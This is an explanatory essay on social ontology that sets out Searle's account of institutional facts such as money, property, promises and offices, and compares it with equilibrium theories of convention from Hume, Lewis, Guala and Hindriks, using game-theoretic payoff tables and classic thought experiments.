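# Money, property, promises and offices: concepts that depend on collective acceptance, and who can learn them

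## What does it mean for a fact to exist only by collective acceptance?

Money, property, promises and public offices exist only because people accept that they do. Philosophers who study such things, in the field called social ontology, start by distinguishing brute facts from institutional facts. A brute fact holds regardless of what anyone accepts. For example, a five-gram coin weighs five grams even if the whole town believes it weighs ten. An institutional fact, such as the fact that the coin is money, holds only because a community accepts it. Collective acceptance is a community's shared recognition that something has a certain standing, called a status, such as that of money, owner or judge.

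Weighing a twenty-dollar bill and analyzing its ink would not explain why a shop accepts it for groceries. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) developed one of the most influential explanations. As a rough test, Searle (2006) asks in *Social Ontology* whether a fact could have held if no conscious being had ever existed. The earth and the moon could still have attracted each other by gravity, but the bill could not have been money, because part of what makes it money is that people think of it as money.

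A twenty-dollar bill's value depends on collective acceptance, not on any one person's opinion. Someone who decides that the bills are worthless is mistaken, and shops will go on taking them. Searle explains this by separating two senses of "subjective". In one sense, a thing is subjective if it needs minds in order to exist, as money and pain do. In the other, a claim is subjective if its truth depends on the speaker's feelings, which the truth of "this is a twenty-dollar bill" does not.

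The bill and the paper are one object about which two different facts hold. Searle gives a similar example in a debate with the philosopher Barry Smith, published as Smith and Searle (2003), *The Construction of Social Reality*. He observes that when he is alone in his room, it contains a citizen, a state employee, a licensed driver and a taxpayer, but only one object, himself.

### Anscombe's grocer

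The contrast between brute facts and facts that need an institution goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *On Brute Facts*, Anscombe (1958) imagines a customer who orders potatoes, receives them with a bill, and then tells the grocer that he owes nothing, since an "owes" can never be derived from an "is". She replies that, given institutions such as buying and selling, owing the grocer consists only of the order, the delivery and the bill. "I owe the grocer" does not describe these background institutions, just as "I gave someone a shilling" does not describe the currency, but it could not be the kind of statement it is without them.

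Whether a debt exists also depends on the context. If the order and the bill were part of an amateur film, the same events would create no debt, even if the customer later ate the potatoes. Anscombe doubts that anyone could list all such exceptions in advance. People manage without a list because an event that ordinarily amounts to a sale is a sale unless something special about the case prevents it.

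Anscombe used "brute" as a relative term. The fact that a grocer carted potatoes to a customer's house and left them there is brute relative to the fact that the grocer supplied them, because a grocer who then sent someone to take the potatoes away again would not have supplied them. The fact that the grocer supplied the potatoes is in turn brute relative to the fact that the grocer is owed money. Anscombe left open whether this series ends. Searle held that it ends in physical facts, such as a coin's weight, which he called brute in an absolute sense.

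### From a wall to a line of stones

Searle set out his account in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and revised it in *Making the Social World* (2010). It begins with the ability to share attitudes. A violinist in an orchestra plays her part as part of *our* playing the symphony, and Searle thinks many animals also have this ability, such as wolves hunting in a pack. Next, people assign functions to objects. One person can use a stump as a chair, and a group can use a log as a bench. At this stage, the function depends on the object's physical properties, since the log can serve as a bench because it holds people up.

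The decisive step comes when an object's function no longer depends on its physical structure. Searle illustrates this with a parable. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps people out because it is high and solid. Over the years it decays until only a line of stones remains, which anyone could step over. People still recognize the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. The stones now keep people out only because the community gives them the status of a boundary.

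When a community regularly confers a status, Searle writes the practice as the rule "X counts as Y in context C", where X is the thing or person that receives the status, Y is the status, and C is the setting in which the community recognizes it. He later called the formula a "useful mnemonic" and did not offer it as a definition. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle allows that a status can arise without a rule, as when a group gets into the habit of making no decisions until Sally arrives and so makes her the boss.

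A status also carries rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers, and these are the point of having it. They give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want at the moment. A man who has promised to give a lecture still has a reason to go even if he wakes up wanting to stay in bed. Rights and duties also separate a status from a mere label. When Searle said in a lecture that being a nerd was not a status, a student objected that it was one at his high school, because the other students expected the class nerd to help with their homework and everyone recognized the obligation.

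Four ordinary cases fit the formula as follows.

| | X | Y | C | Rights and duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | a sheet from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing | a twenty-dollar bill | the United States | the holder may pay debts and taxes with it |
| Plot of land | five years of living on, building on and farming 160 acres | ownership | the United States under the Homestead Act of 1862 | the owner may use the land and keep others off, and must pay tax on it |
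| Promise | saying "I promise to come on Tuesday" | a promise | serious conversation, as opposed to a play | the speaker must come, and the hearer may complain if he does not |
| Judge | a person whom the proper authority has appointed | a judge | the courts of that country | the judge may give rulings, and must follow the law in giving them |

The land example shows the difference between X and Y most clearly. A squatter and an owner can plow the same soil in the same way, but Searle (2015) insists in *Status functions and institutional facts* that occupying land is a brute fact and owning it is not. With the promise, X is a sound that lasts two seconds, while the obligation lasts until Tuesday, even while everyone concerned is asleep. In some cases there is no X at all. Smith pointed out that the money in a bank account is not a physical thing, since the traces on the bank's computer only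 record it. Searle agreed and compared such money to blindfold chess, where a player has a queen without having a piece of wood. The account holder still has the power to buy, and the player the power to move, and other people recognize these powers.

### Chess and traffic

"Counts as" rules are constitutive rules, which make a new kind of act or thing possible. Regulative rules govern behavior that could exist without them. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the rule gone. If a country abolished its speed limits, people would still drive. If nobody had ever adopted the rules of chess, someone might push carved wood around a checkered board, but nobody could put a king in check. The two kinds also differ in what happens when someone breaks them. A driver who does ninety in a fifty zone is still driving, but a player who slides a rook diagonally has not made a chess move.

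Most institutions contain both regulative and constitutive rules. Traffic law regulates driving by requiring drivers to keep to one side of the road, and it also gives some people the status of licensed driver. Some philosophers argue that constitutive rules are only regulative rules under a convenient name, but Searle rejects this view.

Rules of either kind can be norms. A norm is a standard that members of a group hold one another to, about what may, must or must not be done. A sanction is a punishment or show of disapproval for breaking a norm. It can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a cold look. The social theorist Jon Elster held that institutions need formal sanctions. Seumas Miller doubts this in *Social Institutions*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He gives the example of a long-standing exchange of goods among members of different societies that share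 no laws or enforced rules. Disapproval of those who cheat may be enough to keep such a system going.

### What a judge's ruling rests on

When a judge says "the fence must come down", the fence's owner acquires a legal duty to remove it. The same words from a spectator would create no duty. The judge's words count as a ruling because the judge holds an office, the office exists because a law created it, and the law is a law because a legislature with the power to pass it did so. In rules of the form "X counts as Y", the Y of one rule becomes the X of the next. Searle finds the same structure in speech, where certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and a promise of the right sort counts as a contract.

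Statuses also depend on other statuses. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, notes that a dollar bill depends on the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and that a contract to deliver goods presupposes property.

Institutional facts rest on other institutional facts, and ultimately only on acceptance. Flynn (2012), in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, traces one example. Barack Obama could command the United States Army because he was president. He was president because of the electoral college's vote in December 2008 and his swearing-in the next month, and these had their effect because of the Constitution. The Constitution took force when state conventions ratified it, but the rule that their votes would suffice is in Article VII of the Constitution itself. This justification is circular, and the Constitution has force because Americans accept it as valid.

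A community mainly accepts a general rule for what counts as a dollar, so everyone can be wrong about a particular bill. Smith challenged Searle with the case of a forger who floods Albania with fake bills that everyone there takes for real. If whatever people accept as a dollar is a dollar, these bills would seem to be dollars. Searle answered that the bills are fake only by some standard for real ones, and that people also accept this standard. I think the answer works for forgeries, but it leaves open how many people must accept a rule, and how firmly.

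In a passage that Flynn quotes, Searle writes that "Acceptance, in short, does not imply approval", and he adds that a status can survive even if everybody thinks it a bad thing. A republican who pays the king's taxes and obeys the king's judges helps to sustain the monarchy. A status ends when people stop recognizing it. Searle argues that the Soviet system collapsed in 1989 because people no longer accepted the statuses that made it up.

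### What a dog cannot see

A dog watching American football can see a man carry a ball across a line. According to Searle, it cannot see a touchdown, as the players and the crowd do. Better eyesight would not help, because the same light reaches the dog and the crowd. A trainer might teach the dog to bark whenever a man with a ball crosses a line, but then it would bark at practice sessions too. Searle concludes that a status has to be represented in language or other symbols before it can exist. This is a much stronger claim than that a dog cannot see a touchdown, and it is disputed.

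Because these statuses are invisible, societies mark them with things like uniforms, wedding rings and title deeds. These markers help a learner only up to a point, because someone can have the marker without the status, as when an actor wears a police uniform. People can also have a status without its marker. Searle borrows an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, who describes people in countries such as Egypt who have no deed to their land, although their neighbors recognize it as theirs. They can live on it, but no bank will lend against it. Long use makes a status even harder to see. Searle remarks that statuses work best when people take them for granted and hardly notice them, so the adults whom a newcomer watches will seldom have cause to explain them.

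The dog thought experiment makes a good case that no physical description of the man, the ball and the line includes the touchdown. It does not show that a patient observer could never work out the status, since cheers, protests, excuses and apologies can be observed too. But this evidence fits too many explanations. A stranger who watched a market for a week would see bakers hand over bread and receive paper, and might reasonably conclude that they want the paper for its own sake.

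### Conforming, treating as binding, understanding acceptance

A learner can therefore get a convention right in at least three ways. Conforming means acting in line with the convention, for whatever reason. Treating it as binding means holding oneself and others to it, for example by protesting when a third party breaks it. Understanding acceptance means knowing that a status would lapse if the community stopped recognizing it.

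People can conform to a rule without treating it as binding. Searle describes a driver who, leaving the police aside, keeps to the right only because everyone else does. This driver conforms perfectly, but he has no complaint against a stranger who drives on the left of an empty road, and he would switch sides if everyone else did. Searle contrasts him with someone who has made a promise and is still obliged to keep it, however many other people break theirs.

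People can treat a status as binding on everyone without understanding that it depends on collective acceptance. Flynn's example is the Pharaoh, whose authority ancient Egyptians traced to his descent from the sun god Re. Subjects who believed this could think everyone had to obey his commands, and be outraged at a rebel, while supposing that his office was part of nature and would exist whether or not anyone recognized it. Historians would have to establish how many Egyptians thought this way, but the combination is clearly possible.

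The three are also not successive stages. A counterfeiter understands very well that money depends on acceptance, and exploits this for a living, but doesn't treat the law against forgery as binding on himself.

An AI system has to do more than conform to the rules of ownership to respect it. A household robot that has learned to leave alone whatever is in a desk drawer will leave a pen there even after the owner has given it the pen to throw away, and it may clear a guest's wallet off the kitchen table with the newspapers. The robot also needs to treat ownership as binding, or it has no reason to hold back when it would benefit from taking something and nobody is looking. To keep up when people change what counts as whose, it would also have to understand that ownership is up to them.

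## Does acceptance create institutions, or do stable patterns of behavior?

Philosophers disagree about what people have to do to keep an institution such as ownership in existence. Searle argues that they have to recognize it, so a field is a farmer's property because the community accepts that it is. A rival tradition, from the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) through the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) to present-day authors such as Francesco Guala, starts from behavior. In their view, other people keep off the field because each of them does better by keeping off, given what everyone else does. Such a pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own conduct while the others keep to theirs.

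The answer affects what a newcomer to a society must learn to understand ownership. If Searle is right, they have to grasp a status that nobody can see, but if Hume's successors are right, they have learned most of what ownership is once they know when to hold on to things and when to give way.

### Recognition and commitment

The philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Raimo Tuomela think that people accept an institution only if they commit themselves to it together, which takes more than recognizing it. Two people make a somewhat similar commitment when they set out on a walk together. Neither can end it by silently turning off at a corner, and if one does turn off, the other has standing to complain. Gilbert thinks that conventions bind in the same way, which would explain why people rebuke those who break them. Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, attribute a view of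 this kind to Searle in 1995 but note that he had abandoned it by 2010. His later version requires only that each person recognizes the status and knows that the others do too.

Joint commitment explains a chess club better than it explains a currency. Hundreds of millions of people use the dollar, and few of them have done anything that looks like jointly committing to it with strangers abroad. Searle's later version avoids this difficulty but cannot explain the rebuke, because people can all recognize that something is money without owing each other anything.

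### Hume's rowers and Lewis's drivers

Hume begins *Of the origin of justice and property* by arguing that people have to live together because no other animal has so many needs and so few means of meeting them. Possessions cause most of the trouble between them, because they are scarce and pass easily from one person to another. Everyone would be better off if people left each other's possessions alone.

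Hume denied that people had to promise to leave each other's goods alone, since he took promises to be a convention too. Two men in a boat row together without having promised anything, because each can see that rowing works only if both do it. People come to leave each other's goods alone in the same way, but gradually, as they suffer from breaches and begin to expect restraint from one another. According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, the ideas of property, rights and obligation arise only after the convention, so people kept off each other's fields before anyone thought of them as property. John Locke had looked for a natural relation between owners and their things, but Hume looked at the practical origins of people's attitudes to those things, as Queloz (2021) explains in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*.

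Lewis gave this idea a precise form in *Convention* (1969). He was responding to W. V. Quine's argument that people could not have founded their first language by agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree in. Lewis therefore developed a theory of convention that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, invokes neither explicit nor tacit agreement. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the simplest case. Two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two drivers who meet on a road are in this position. "Both keep right" is an equilibrium, and so is "both keep left". Lewis's full definition also requires that nearly everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and wants to conform provided that the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and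 so on.

### The ownership game

Unlike drivers settling on a side of the road, two farmers who want the same field care who gets it. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied such conflicts with a game called hawk-dove. Suppose a field is worth 4 and the loser of a fight loses 8. Two people meet, and chance decides which of them already holds the field. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the field and get 2 each. If both fight, each is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 8, an average of −2.

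The table shows the average earnings of a person using the strategy on the left against each kind of opponent. "Holder keeps" means fighting if you hold the field and yielding if you do not. "Holder gives way" means the reverse.

| | against always fight | against always yield | against holder keeps | against holder gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight | −2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Always yield | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
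| Holder keeps | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Holder gives way | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The third column shows why ownership lasts. Where everyone follows "holder keeps", nobody can do better by abandoning the rule. A person who follows it gets 4 when holding the field and 0 when not, an average of 2. Someone who always fights gets 4 when holding the field but −2 when not, because the other person fights back, for an average of 1. Someone who always yields gets 2 when holding the field, because the two people share it, and 0 when not, which also averages 1.

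Always fighting and always yielding are not stable in this way, because a person does better by yielding when everyone else fights and by fighting when everyone else yields. Such a population settles with half its members fighting and half yielding, and everyone earns 1. A rule about who holds the field raises everyone's earnings to 2.

The reverse rule, under which holders give way to newcomers, does just as well. Where people follow it, a person who conforms gets 2, the two unconditional strategies get 1, and someone who insists on keeping what he holds gets 0, because he fights when others fight and yields when they yield. The convention is arbitrary in the sense that the game gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other, though in real life the reverse rule would be a nuisance, since whoever took a field would have to surrender it to the next arrival. A clever stranger who knew what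 fields are worth and how harmful fights are could work out that a community would probably have some rule, but would have to watch or ask to find out which. Guala and Hindriks concede that game theory does not explain which signals people come to rely on, and leave that to history and psychology.

An equilibrium does not have to be good for everyone either. Suppose one person holds the field nine times out of ten. By respecting the rule, the other earns 0.4 on average, less than the 1 she would earn without the rule. But if she alone began to fight every time, she would earn −1.4, so she goes on respecting it. The landless could be in the same position. This answers Searle's objection that, since many people gain nothing from the enormous holdings of others, no equilibrium sustains property. His historical objection is stronger. The federal government imposed the Homestead Act, which did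 not grow out of farmers' habits, and families cheated by claiming adjacent plots to make one big farm. Guala and Hindriks can reply that a government changes the game when it makes credible threats, but then the pattern that matters includes the conduct of officials, whose powers are statuses too.

### Could people do without the word "owner"?

Frank Hindriks and Guala think that both camps are describing the same thing. In Hindriks and Guala (2014), *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, they argue that neither a rule nor an equilibrium is enough on its own to make an institution. For example, a French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, and ministers were still proposing to repeal it in 2010, long after people had forgotten it. Many North American highways have a limit of 65 miles per hour, but drivers actually observe a limit of about 75. And if two criminals each do best by betraying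 the other, whatever the other does, then mutual betrayal is an equilibrium, but nobody would call it an institution. They conclude that an institution is a rule in equilibrium, where people coordinate using a shared signal and represent the rule to themselves in symbols.

Guala and Hindriks retell Searle's parable of the decayed wall, with a river in place of the wall, to show how a shared signal helps. Two peoples, whom they name after the Nuer and the Dinka of East Africa, graze cattle on opposite banks. When the river dries up, either could cross. Grazing a pasture alone is worth 2, staying off it is worth 1, and if both graze it they fight and get 0. If each side tossed its own coin to decide whether to graze, both would average 1. If they tossed one coin in public to decide whose turn it was, both would average 1.5. The dry riverbed coordinates them as the public coin would, since each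 side grazes only its own bank. Each herder sees a rule to follow in what an outside observer sees as a regularity.

Nothing in this story requires a word for property. Hindriks and Guala start from a single rule, by which the first occupier of a plot gets an exclusive right to use it. They then cut the rule in two and insert a word:

- If a person first occupies a piece of land, it is her property.
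- If land is someone's property, she alone has the right to use it.

These two sentences form a constitutive rule of the kind that Searle thinks makes institutions possible. But if you delete "property" and join what remains, you get the original regulative rule back. Hindriks and Guala infer that the word abbreviates a set of conditional rules and creates nothing. People coin such words when the set gets long. There is no such noun for driving on the left because one rule covers it.

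The abbreviation "owner" reduces the number of rules people need. In an imaginary village, people can acquire land in four ways (by clearing it, buying it, inheriting it or receiving it as a gift), and owners have five rights (to farm the land, keep others off, lend it, sell it and leave it to their children). Without the word "owner", the villagers need twenty rules, one linking each way of acquiring land to each right. With it, they need nine: four about who is an owner and five about what owners may do.

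If Hindriks and Guala are right, a learner who has mastered all twenty rules but has no concept of an owner behaves just as the villagers do. He could treat the rules as binding, by protesting when a stranger grazes cattle on a neighbor's plot. He could even understand that they rest on acceptance, if he saw that the village might switch to other rules. But if the village began to give out land by lottery, a villager who heard that the winner owns the plot could infer all five rights at once. The learner would have to pick up five new rules, and until he did, he might keep off the winner's land and yet be baffled when she sold it. We can therefore describe what the villagers do without the word "owner", but a learner who lacked the concept would adapt more slowly. He might also form the concept without ever hearing the word, by noticing that the same five rights always come together.

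The economist Robert Sugden thinks even Hindriks and Guala's account is too demanding, because it requires symbols. They require symbols partly to exclude animals, such as butterflies that defend patches of sunlight. In *On 'common-sense ontology'*, Sugden replies that people and many animals learn by experience to repeat what has brought rewards, and that each individual's behavior is part of what the others learn from. A convention can emerge from this without anyone reasoning about the group or collectively accepting anything. If he is right, a learner can conform through trial and error alone. Sugden grants that language and symbolic reasoning let people do more than his theory explains.

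### What the critics say is lost

Searle thinks the reduction introduces rights without explaining them. The strategies in the ownership game have the form "use the land if you occupied it first", which is an order, but an owner is free to leave her land unused. Hindriks and Guala use the word "right" when they summarize these strategies, and Searle asks where it comes from.

Guala and Hindriks offer a partial answer by treating a permission as the absence of a prohibition, so that the farmer's right consists mainly in the fact that others must not use her field. They still have to account for the prohibition, which they represent as a lower payoff for breaking the rule, whether because of guilt, resentment or punishment. In the ownership game, if the field becomes worth 10 while losing a fight still means losing 8, a fight is worth 1 on average, so people gain by attacking holders and the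 convention collapses. If an attack also brings guilt or disapproval equivalent to a loss of 2, it is worth −1 on average, and the convention holds again.

Searle holds that recognizing an obligation can itself give a person the desire to fulfill it, and that an obligation is not one more drawback to weigh. He complains that his opponents have to treat the satisfaction of keeping a promise like the pleasure of drinking a beer. Hindriks and Guala (2015) reply in *Understanding institutions* that a theory of institutions should be compatible with different accounts of what makes people override selfish desires. Guala goes further in *The Normativity of Institutions* and denies that institutions have to be normative at all.

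Lowering a person's payoff by 2 keeps them off the field whether the reduction stands for guilt or for fear of the police. But someone who fears only the police would happily see them disbanded, and has no reason to protest when someone robs a stranger. The payoffs can show that this person and the one who would feel guilty both conform, but not which of them treats ownership as binding.

Other commentators on the proposal favored either equilibria or rules. Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, regards Lewis's equilibrium theory as the fundamental one. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, returns to rules because he thinks a definition should classify things and outcomes such as equilibria are a poor basis for doing so.

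### The painting in the cellar

In an exchange with Searle, Barry Smith tested the acceptance view on money in a bank account, which has no physical bearer. He argued that such money leaves Searle with awkward choices. Searle could deny that it exists, give a separate account of it, or fall back on his own remark that money and governments are only placeholders for patterns of activity. The last option is very close to what the equilibrium theorists believe. Smith considered it bad ontology, because a driver's license is not the same thing as the activities that surround it.

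In one of Smith's cases, a family from Genoa acquires a painting in Amsterdam, and it turns up in their cellar ninety years later. No document recorded the deal, and it takes a ten-year investigation to establish that the painting had been theirs all along. Searle replies that once people have created a status, it needs no physical object to carry it. A corporation, for example, may be nothing but a set of rights and duties. He adds that disputes about who owns what are for judges to settle, and that his theory describes what the parties are disputing.

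The painting is at least as hard for the view that institutions are patterns of behavior, since for ninety years nobody behaved in any way toward it. Another of Smith's cases is harder still. A man kills a woman, buries her under the concrete of her cellar, alters the land register and lives in her house. Everybody treats him exactly as they would treat a real owner, but he does not own the house. In a real example, people treated the Berlin Wall as the border of West Berlin in almost all dealings, but the border that the authorities recognized lay some meters away, and the strip between belonged to East Germany.

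A general rule settles each of these cases. Neighbors defer to the murderer because they follow a rule about inheritance and sale and have false beliefs about how he got the house. If they found the body, the same rule would lead them to stop. An equilibrium explains why such a rule stays in force, but people have to consult the rule to find out whose house it is. A learner who copied only the neighbors' deference could not tell that they were mistaken.

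### Recessions

The philosopher Amie Thomasson raised a different problem, which is that an economy can be in recession when nobody thinks it is, or even if nobody has the concept of a recession. Recessions depend on human institutions, but people discover them much as they discover diseases. For example, the committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier.

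Searle replied that recessions are "systematic fallouts" of institutional facts. People have to recognize money, wages and debts, and a recession is a consequence of what they then do. A recession gives nobody rights or duties, so it is not a status. The reply is sound, but it narrows his theory by leaving out much of what economists study. A recession can also become a status. If a law granted extra benefits to the unemployed during a recession, an official declaration of one would confer rights, and people could dispute whether the declaration was valid.

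According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Understanding Institutions* (2016), Guala instead holds that institutions depend causally on people's representations. Beliefs about money help produce the behavior that sustains it, but they don't determine what money is, so a whole society could be wrong about it. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer thinks most societies are wrong about it. In *What is an institution, that people may participate in it?* (2009), he observes that people commonly feel that marriage is more than shared ideas and norms, and that money has a value of its own. He suggests that the mistake may be useful, because it is easier to predict people's conduct from "the justice system" than from each person's beliefs.

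### Dissenters

An anarchist who rejects all property does not seem to accept it, yet property exists in her town. Searle's reply, that acceptance does not imply approval, covers an anarchist who objects but still pays her rent, but not one who refuses to comply. The equilibrium view explains why the town can ignore her refusal. In the ownership game, someone who fights for everything earns 1 less than the people who respect holders, no matter how many others join her.

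People who follow a different rule are more of a threat. If some of the town follow "holder keeps" and the rest follow "holder gives way", each person earns 2 from meeting someone with the same rule and 0 from meeting someone with the other. In this very simple game, a rule wins if more than half of the town accepts it. In a real town, the threshold would depend on who meets whom and on what the police do.

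Dissenters usually think that the others are making a mistake, but it is hard to explain on Searle's theory what that mistake could be. If a community's acceptance is what makes someone king, the community cannot be wrong that he is king. Flynn proposes that many institutions also rest on beliefs about what is true independently of any institution. Catholics accept the pope's authority because they believe that God established Peter as leader of the apostles, and a dissenter can say that this belief is false. Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, makes a moral version of the objection. If rights exist only through acceptance, then there are no human rights in a society where nobody respects them. Searle can answer that institutional duties are not moral duties, so a slaveholder may have a legal right and still do a terrible wrong by using it. Equilibrium theorists need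 the same distinction, since slavery can be a stable pattern of behavior too.

### Is the account circular?

If money is whatever people believe to be money, it is hard to say what they believe. Replacing "money" with its definition gives "whatever people believe to be whatever people believe to be money", and the replacement can be repeated forever. Smith describes the difficulty as one about learning, since nobody could find out that something counts as a promise without already knowing what a promise is. If this were right, no newcomer could learn what a promise is.

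Searle answered the objection about money in 1995. He argued that the word "money" stands for a place in a network of activities such as buying, selling and paying debts, and that people can believe a piece of paper has that place without using the word in the belief. Hindriks and Guala make this more exact by separating what money does from what qualifies as money. Money is a medium of exchange, something that people accept in trade because they can pass it on. Squirrel pelts had that role in medieval Finland. A trader who had never heard of money could have seen that people took pelts they didn't intend to wear and exchanged them for grain. The definition is therefore no longer circular, and a newcomer can start learning the concept by watching people trade.

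Another kind of circularity remains. A Finnish farmer took pelts because he expected the miller to take them, and the miller took them because he expected the same of others. This circularity is harmless, because an equilibrium consists of such mutual expectations, and people can develop them gradually, as Hume's rowers come to row in time. These expectations explain why the miller accepts a pelt today, but not why he owes the farmer flour if he takes the pelt now and says he will deliver the flour on Friday.

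## Why does a promise bind?

If the miller said "I promise", most people would say that he owes the flour because he said so. This is an unusual kind of duty, which he seems to have created by speaking. People have a duty not to injure anyone, and they never chose it. The miller, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out, owes the flour only to the person he promised it to, and only because he took the duty on.

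Promises are also the hardest case for the idea that obligations come from a social practice. Two castaways on an island have no use for a president or a land registry. But if one says, "I'll watch the fire tonight if you watch it tomorrow", and the other sleeps that night while he keeps watch, the other seems obliged to take his turn.

### Hume's two farmers

In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume imagines two neighbors whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, and neither is fond of the other. Suppose a day's help leaves the helper worse off by 1 and the neighbor better off by 3. If they trade days, each gains 2. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he is better off by 1 if he stays home on the second day. His neighbor foresees this and never helps him, so both lose their harvests. They cannot swap their help on the spot, as they could sacks of grain,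 because tomorrow's work does not exist yet.

Hume's solution is a form of words, "I promise", and anyone who says it and then fails to perform will never be trusted again. Staying at home still saves the first farmer 1 this year, but he now loses 2 in every later year. Self-interest is therefore the first reason to keep promises. Hume adds that a moral feeling joins it later, with help from education and politicians. An old farmer bringing in his last harvest saves 1 by breaking his word and loses nothing, so only the moral feeling gives him a reason to keep it.

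Hume rejects the common view that a promise binds because of something the speaker does in his own mind, which the words only report. This mental act cannot be a resolution, because a man who resolves to rise early may change his mind. It cannot be a desire, since people promise to do things they dread. It cannot be willing the promised action, because the will affects only what we do now, and promises concern the future. The remaining candidate is willing the obligation itself, but in Hume's theory duties depend on feelings of approval and disapproval, which nobody can change at will.

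Hume concludes that two people who had never known society could not make promises to each other, even if they could read each other's thoughts, because they would lack the convention of promising. Yet he thinks a newcomer would pick up the convention quickly, since the "shortest experience of society" shows everyone its advantages.

Hume argues that only public convenience explains the odd rules about which promises count. A promise binds a man who secretly intends not to pay, but not one who is plainly joking. A wounded man who promises a surgeon money must pay, while one who promises a robber money need not, though both speak from fear of death. The case of the secret intention is good evidence against the idea that a mental act makes a promise binding. The robber's case is weaker evidence for Hume's view, because the robber created the danger and the surgeon did not, and that difference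 would matter without any convention.

If Hume is right, promises rest on acceptance, and most people who keep them misunderstand why they should. They imagine that promising involves an act of willing an obligation, but no such act exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the claim that promises are conventional. It can mean that promises could not exist without a convention, or that the convention makes them binding. Hume held the first view, and Thomas Hobbes came closer to the second. Hobbes thought that people could transfer their rights by an act of will, with no convention at all, but that any reasonable suspicion voids such agreements where no government enforces them. On his view, the two farmers could make a promise without a government, but neither would be wise to work first.

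### A promise to a dying father

Suppose a son promises his dying father to handle the estate in a certain way, and nobody else hears it. Breaking the promise would harm neither his reputation nor the practice of promising. The philosopher W. D. Ross used cases like this against utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, because the son seems just as bound as if others had heard the promise.

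Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, replies on the utilitarians' behalf by separating the justification of a practice from that of an act within it. A judge sends a man to jail because he robbed a bank, while a legislator sets up the practice of jailing people because it protects everyone else. Similarly, good consequences can justify having a practice of promising, but they do not entitle the son to weigh the consequences of keeping this promise. The point of promising is to give up that freedom, so that others can plan. If the practice let sons reconsider once their fathers were dead, no dying man could get the kind of promise he wanted.

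Rawls thinks that philosophers miss this because they picture all rules as summaries of past decisions. Some rules are, such as one adopted by a doctor who has often decided against telling dying patients the truth. Doctors could lie to dying patients without that rule. But the rules of a practice are constitutive, so without the rules of baseball nobody could steal a base. If a batter asked for an exception to the rules because a fourth strike would be best on the whole, people would assume he was joking.

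Rawls treats promises the same way. A practice can allow excuses, for example when keeping a promise would have terrible results. But someone whose only excuse is that breaking his promise was "best on the whole" makes us doubt that he knows what "I promise" means. Adults correct a child who offers this excuse, and Rawls regards the correction as part of learning the concept. A creature outside any such practice could make the sounds, and even do what it said, but it would not have promised anything.

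This explains which excuses a promiser may use, but not why he should care about the practice. Rawls answered that question in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with a principle of fairness, under which someone who willingly takes the benefits of a just institution has to do his part in it. A promise-breaker is then like a passenger who rides without a ticket. But fare-dodging wrongs everyone who pays, whereas a broken promise seems mainly to wrong the person who received it.

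### From "is" to "ought" in five steps

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, Searle (1964) tried to show that a plain description of what someone said can entail that he ought to do something. Hume was thought to have ruled this out. Searle's argument has five steps, connected by extra premises.

| Step | What Searle adds to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars" | Nothing, since anyone present could hear it |
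| 2. Jones promised to pay | In English, saying this in the right conditions is promising, and the conditions hold: both men are conscious, Jones is serious, nobody is acting in a play |
| 3. Jones undertook an obligation to pay | Promising is, by definition, undertaking an obligation |
| 4. Jones has an obligation to pay | Whoever undertakes an obligation has one, other things being equal, and here they are equal |
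| 5. Jones ought to pay | People ought to meet their obligations, other things being equal, and here they are equal |

Searle responds to the worry that the phrase "other things being equal" hides a value judgment. He says it requires one only if somebody actually has a reason why Jones should not pay. If nobody does, the obligation stands. He would also accept the conclusion "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay", which is still an "ought" statement.

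A critic might say that the argument depends on the moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replies that this principle is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides", because anyone who calls something a promise already grants that the speaker ought to keep it. Whether we should have the institution of promising is a separate, substantive question.

The main objection is that an anthropologist studying a foreign people could go through all five steps without committing herself to anything. She would report that Jones did what they call promising and that, according to them, he ought to pay. Searle grants that she can build such an argument, but says that it does not make the original invalid. He is right about the logic, but anyone who states step 2 in his own voice has already joined the institution, which the anthropologist declines to do.

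The difficulty with Searle's method is easier to see with dueling than with promising. In a society where slapping a man with a glove obliges him to fight a duel, someone slaps Brown. By Searle's method, Brown has received a challenge, so he has an obligation to fight, so he ought to fight. A neighbor who thinks dueling is barbaric can agree that Brown was slapped and that the custom exists, but deny that he ought to fight. The method seems to establish only what Brown ought to do by the rules of dueling.

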